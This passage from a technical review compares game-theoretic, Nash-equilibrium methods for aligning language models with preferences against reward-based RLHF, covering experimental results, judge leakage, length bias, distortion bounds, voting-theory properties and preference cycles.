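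Even the larger differences are uncertain because they come from single runs. A run that used the full method's minimum rating margin, but in a separate pipeline with a cap on training steps, scored 37.7%, about 6 points below the full method. Switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues also trained models with SPPO and online DPO, and both finished below the starting model. They draw no conclusion about either method because they tuned only the learning rate.

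### Related judges and longer answers

In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher answers, rated the candidates, supplied the opponent's answers in the test and judged the test. A student that learned to write like GPT-4o could score well for that reason alone. This effect is called preference leakage, and Tsai and colleagues cite measurements of it by Li and colleagues. The average leakage score was about 24% when the judge and the source of the training data were the same model, and about 3% to 9% when they belonged to the same family. These figures come from other experiments, so subtracting them from the DNO gains would not give a corrected result.

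When Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large replaced GPT-4o as the rater, the length-controlled gain fell to 62% of its original size for Llama and 82% for Mistral. GPT-4o remained the test judge, so the drop could reflect either less accurate ratings or less resemblance between the rater and the judge. These explanations are even harder to separate because Tsai and colleagues have no record of which model wrote the teacher answers in these runs.

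Leakage is less of a problem when every method in a comparison learns from the same judge. Tiapkin and colleagues used Gemma models throughout, so any similarity between the models may inflate the 94% win rate over the supervised model. It is less likely to explain why Nash Prox beat online DPO and online IPO, which learned from the same judge.

Longer answers are a plausible explanation for some gains but not others. Llama's answers grew by only 9% over three rounds of SPPO, while its score rose by 16 points. During DNO, Llama's answers grew by 69%, and Mistral's became more than five times as long. DNO's rating step has no explicit control for length. The length-controlled score is meant to correct for length, but nobody has checked that the correction works for answers as long as Mistral's, which averaged 7,506 characters. Comparing answers of similar length would test the correction directly.

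Few test prompts also appeared in training, with at most 13 of the 805 AlpacaEval instructions repeated word for word. A more basic limitation is that AI models judged the answers in all of these studies. The results measure those judges' preferences, which can be far from quality, as the constant answer that scored 86.5% shows.

### Cost and adoption

The methods with the best tabular guarantees sometimes need too much compute to test on language models. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model comparison because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 GPU-hours. Nash-MD was slow because it samples from a mixture of two models, and EGPO was slow because its published code repeatedly moves the optimiser's data in and out of GPU memory. A better implementation of EGPO might be much faster.

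A three-round DNO run took at most 180 GPU-hours and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. The number of judgments also depends on how a method uses its samples. For SPPO, Wu and colleagues compare every pair of answers to a prompt, which would take 28 comparisons for eight answers. INPO's experiments used a small tournament to find the best and worst of eight answers in 11 comparisons.

The models tuned in the later experiments had 2 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Researchers at Google DeepMind led the work on Nash-MD and contributed to Nash Prox, but this does not establish that the laboratory uses either method to train the models it releases.

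Training a rival to beat a finished 8-billion-parameter model should take about as much computation as a DNO run, and perhaps less, because the finished model's answers can be generated once and reused. The computation required therefore does not explain why nobody has published such a test. If several rivals trained from different starting models all failed to win much more than half the time, that would be much stronger evidence that the model is near equilibrium than a win over the supervised model, which nearly every method already achieves. It would still not be proof.

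## What an equilibrium policy does and does not promise

Suppose training reached the exact equilibrium of the original game, with no penalty, no sampling error and no approximation by a network. The resulting policy π* satisfies

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π' in the class,

where P averages over the prompt distribution and comes from the preference function used in training. Each part of this statement limits what it guarantees.

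### The terms of the guarantee

In the game between A, B and C, the equilibrium policy ties with every rival, winning half the time, even against a policy that always answers B. Always answering A would beat that rival 80% of the time. The equilibrium policy doesn't exploit weak opponents in this way because a strong opponent could exploit any policy that did.

An equilibrium policy can win at least half of its comparisons on average over prompts and still do badly on some of them. This cannot happen if the response distribution can be set independently for each prompt, but it may happen with a neural network. The network could lose 90% of its comparisons on a tenth of the prompts and still win 50.5% overall by winning 55% on the rest.

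The average over raters can hide dissatisfied people in the same way. If 51% of raters prefer one response to every alternative, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if the other 49% would reject it every time. The average also doesn't account for how strongly raters feel, so a rater who finds the response useless counts as much as one who slightly prefers it.

The guarantee applies only to the judge's preferences, which may differ from those of human raters. If the judge makes large errors on unusual responses, another policy may easily beat the equilibrium policy with human raters. An exact solver is more likely than a weak one to find the responses on which the judge errs.

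### When the game changes the answer

When preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the top-scoring response beats every other, so the game's equilibrium and unpenalised reward maximisation both choose it. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, in games without ties, the equilibrium policy randomises if and only if no response beats every other.

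The equilibrium and a Bradley–Terry fit can disagree even when one option beats every other by majority vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the equilibrium is blue. But all five people prefer red to green, so red's average win rate is 70%, while blue's is 60%. A Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled comparisons therefore ranks red first. Without green, it would rank blue first.

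Green comes directly after red in all five rankings, so voting theorists call the two colours clones. They call these equilibria maximal lotteries, which are clone-consistent, meaning that adding clones of red cannot lower blue's probability. This matters for text because almost any response has a huge number of near-copies. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomised voting rule to meet a version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, which no non-random rule can meet.

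The equilibrium satisfies one of those conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, only in a limited sense. Removing a response that an equilibrium never gives leaves that equilibrium unchanged, but removing one it sometimes gives can change the relative probabilities of the others. If B is removed, for example, only A and C remain, and C beats A 60% of the time, so A's probability falls from one third to zero.

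### Three types of rater

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also responds better to changes in the population. In their example, each type of rater cares about only one of the three pairs and chooses at random between the others. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and each other type 1/3 + ε/2. Adding up the types gives

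- P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2,
- P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4,
- P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4.

The average win rates of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 1/2 + 3ε/8, 1/2 − 3ε/8 and 1/2, so the fitted reward ranks y₁ first when ε is positive and y₂ first when it is negative. In the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so y₁ and y₂ each have probability 1/3 + ε/2 and y₃ has probability 1/3 − ε.

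| ε | Share of type 1 | Reward-based choice | Strongest rival's win rate against it | Equilibrium (y₁, y₂, y₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 35.3% | Always y₂ | 66% (y₃) | (0.323, 0.323, 0.353) |
| 0 | 33.3% | None, all scores equal | | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| 0.02 | 31.3% | Always y₁ | 66% (y₂) | (0.343, 0.343, 0.313) |

A tiny change in the population switches the reward-based choice completely, while the equilibrium barely moves.

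The contrast is weaker in practice because RLHF has a penalty. For small ε, the fitted scores are about ε, −ε and 0. With β = 0.1, a uniform reference and ε = 0.02, RLHF gives the responses probabilities of about (0.40, 0.27, 0.33), which also change smoothly with ε. The unpenalised equilibrium can jump too. With only two responses, it switches from always giving the first to always giving the second when support for the first falls from 51% to 49%.

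The equilibrium does not represent the types in proportion to their numbers either. When type 1 becomes rarer, y₂ becomes more likely, even though type 1 favours it. The added probability comes from y₃, about which type 1 has no opinion.

### What comparisons lose about strength of preference

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. Each rater assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y' with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y'))). The larger s is, the more reliably raters choose the response they value more. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest.

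The 50% guarantee leads to a bound in a few lines. As a function of the utility difference t, σ(st) − 1/2 flattens out between 0 and 1. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope s/4, and above the straight line to its endpoint, which has slope c = σ(s) − 1/2. Using the tangent when u ≥ v and the line when u < v gives, for any utilities u and v,

σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (s/4)u − cv.

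Let u be a rater's utility for a response from the equilibrium policy and v the utility for one from the best policy. Averaged over raters and responses, the left side is at least zero, because the equilibrium wins at least half the time. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most s/(4c) times the equilibrium's, and

s/(4c) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller ratio if each rater gives only one comparison. For RLHF without a KL constraint, their upper bound is the square of this ratio.

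| s | Distortion of the equilibrium | Upper bound for RLHF, no KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true worst case may be lower than the value in the last column, but for large s it is at least about twice the equilibrium policy's.

A population with s = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. About 2.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining raters value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The exact split is chosen so that every pair of responses ties. The special response has an average utility of 0.025 and each other response has 0.010, but no method can identify the special response from single comparisons by different raters, however many it collects.

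With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s. A numerical version of the proof uses s = 10 and three responses, a, b and c. One rater in 2,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. All other raters value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Suppose c appears in the data 10,000 times as often as a or b. The fitted scores then depend almost entirely on comparisons with c, which a and b nearly always lose. b loses slightly less often than a, so it gets a higher score. If the reference model almost never answers c, and the constraint leaves a free choice only between a and b, RLHF selects b, whose average utility is 1/200 of a's. The equilibrium selects a, which raters prefer to b 73% of the time.

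This failure requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's responses. The data often come from the reference model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do in that case. The equilibrium's bound holds in both cases. If a KL penalty replaces the constraint, the bound applies against policies no further from the reference model than the equilibrium policy is.

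### What the voting properties leave undetermined

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, every equilibrium policy is Smith consistent, meaning that it gives responses only from the Smith set. This is the smallest group of responses such that most raters prefer each member to any response outside the group. The guarantee holds even when no single response beats all the others.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which other payoffs make the game Smith consistent. They replace the win probability t with a function Ψ(t) that is continuous at one half. The game is then Smith consistent exactly when Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t below one half. Many functions meet both conditions, including the log-odds. They also show that a payoff based only on which response the majority prefers is Smith consistent,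 although it isn't continuous.

These payoffs lead to different policies. In the game between A, B and C, win probabilities give (0.33, 0.17, 0.50), log-odds give (0.32, 0.15, 0.53), and majorities give one third each. Smith consistency therefore does not single out the standard game. The reason to prefer win probabilities is that, of the three policies, only theirs satisfies the 50% guarantee.

The result also shows that when one response beats all others, a judge can get every margin wrong and still lead to that response, provided it identifies the majority correctly in each pair and scores identical responses as even. Smith consistency also requires the judge's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to sum to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

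For example, suppose three responses form a cycle in which each wins 70% of the time, and all three beat a fourth response 55% of the time. A judge reports the 70% wins as 60% and the 30% wins as 20%, but is accurate about the fourth response. By the judge's reports, each of the first three wins 43% of the time against an even mixture of the three, while the fourth wins 45%. The policy with the best worst-case payoff then always gives the fourth response, even though it loses to each of the others. Developers can avoid this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which here recovers the correct 70%.

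### Disagreement and random answers

Liu and colleagues present randomising as a way to preserve minority preferences. It does so only when there is no outright winner. If 51% of people prefer the same response to every other, the policy always gives that response, and the preferences of the other 49% have no effect. Under an alternative standard, preference matching, the model would give each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's Bradley–Terry score. With two responses and a 51–49 split, it would give them 51% and 49% of the time.

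Shi and colleagues prove that no practical payoff can make the equilibrium match every such target. Their result covers payoffs that depend smoothly on the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, are constant when a response is compared with itself, and do not depend on the number of possible responses. They give a payoff that works if it can depend on that number, but it is impractical for text, where the number is enormous and unknown. RLHF can reach this target more easily, because its closed-form solution equals the matching policy when the reference is uniform and β = 1.

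Whether developers should want random answers depends on the prompt. Variety is harmless when someone asks for a poem. If the prompt asks for a legal or medical judgment, two people in the same situation could get contradictory advice, and the policy's guarantee of a tie on average does not help either of them.

### How often preferences go in circles

If preference cycles are rare, the equilibrium policy seldom needs to randomise, but cycles can occur even within one person's preferences. In 1954 Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners: x was the most intelligent, y the best-looking and z the richest. The choices of 17 students formed a cycle. The majority preferences also formed a cycle: 39 students preferred x to y, 57 preferred y to z and 33 preferred z to x. The equilibrium for these numbers gives x 72% of the time, y 6% and z 22%. A Bradley–Terry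 fit would rank y first because of its large win over z, even though 63% of the students preferred x to y.

In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly as the prize fell. Many took the larger prize when two gambles were similar but the better odds when they were far apart, so their preferences formed a cycle. Neither this experiment nor May's measures how common cycles are, because May made each option best on a different trait and Tversky selected participants who tended to be inconsistent in a preliminary session.

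Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random and found a majority cycle about 6% of the time, even though each person's own ranking was consistent. They also prove that, with a fixed number of labelers (at least three), the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. The probability that some response beats all the others tends to zero.

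These theorems are weaker evidence about large populations than they seem. In the model, each labeler draws a ranking at random using a positive weight for each response. Across a large population, the share of labelers who rank y above y' is then the weight of y divided by the sum of the weights of y and y'. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which allows no cycles. For a given set of responses with different weights, cycles arise because there are few labelers, and they disappear as more are added.

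*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports how often AI judges' preferences were cyclic: in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles at least a quarter of the time. Some of these cycles may be structured rather than random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model can switch between several consistent rankings, so that its choices look cyclic only when researchers pool them.

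Comparable figures for people judging language-model answers are hard to find. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both train preference models on cycles, but had to construct the cycles themselves. They take responses rated on several criteria and change the criterion from one pair to the next, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. Their results test whether a model can represent a cycle, so they are not evidence about whether real raters produce one.

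Even a common cycle may matter little. It does not affect the equilibrium if some other response beats every response in it. In a cycle of three with no such response, the best single answer loses only by the smallest of the three margins. For May's students that answer is x, which loses to z 53% of the time. Randomising helps substantially only when all three margins are large. A reward model can also fail when there is no cycle, as it did for the five people choosing colours, where the fit missed the majority choice.

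### Other targets

Several proposals keep the game but change the players' objectives. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses the fact that the equilibrium's distortion bound applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. Its method lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, and limits how far any fixed rival policy can beat it within each group, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary equilibrium. Developers have to specify the groups in advance and know each user's membership.

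Horwitz and colleagues object to averaging because two policies with the same average win rate can have very different worst cases. Suppose one response wins half the time against each of the opponent's answers, while another wins 90% of the time against half of them and 10% against the rest. The ordinary game treats the two responses as equal. In a risk-sensitive game, players give extra weight to bad outcomes and prefer the first. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play with a single policy still finds the equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the risk aversion. In their experiments, safety win rates improved without a statistically significant fall in preference win rates.

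In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other replies. Moving first is no disadvantage if the second player sees only the first player's policy, but a rival who sees the actual answer is much stronger. Against the equilibrium mixture of A, B and C, that rival can always choose the response that usually beats the one given, and so wins 68% of the time. The best first move is then to answer A every time and lose 60%. Horwitz and colleagues use a Stackelberg game to correct errors in estimating risk. Estimates from a few samples are usually biased, so they add a second player that tracks the bias and corrects it. The target remains the risk-sensitive equilibrium.
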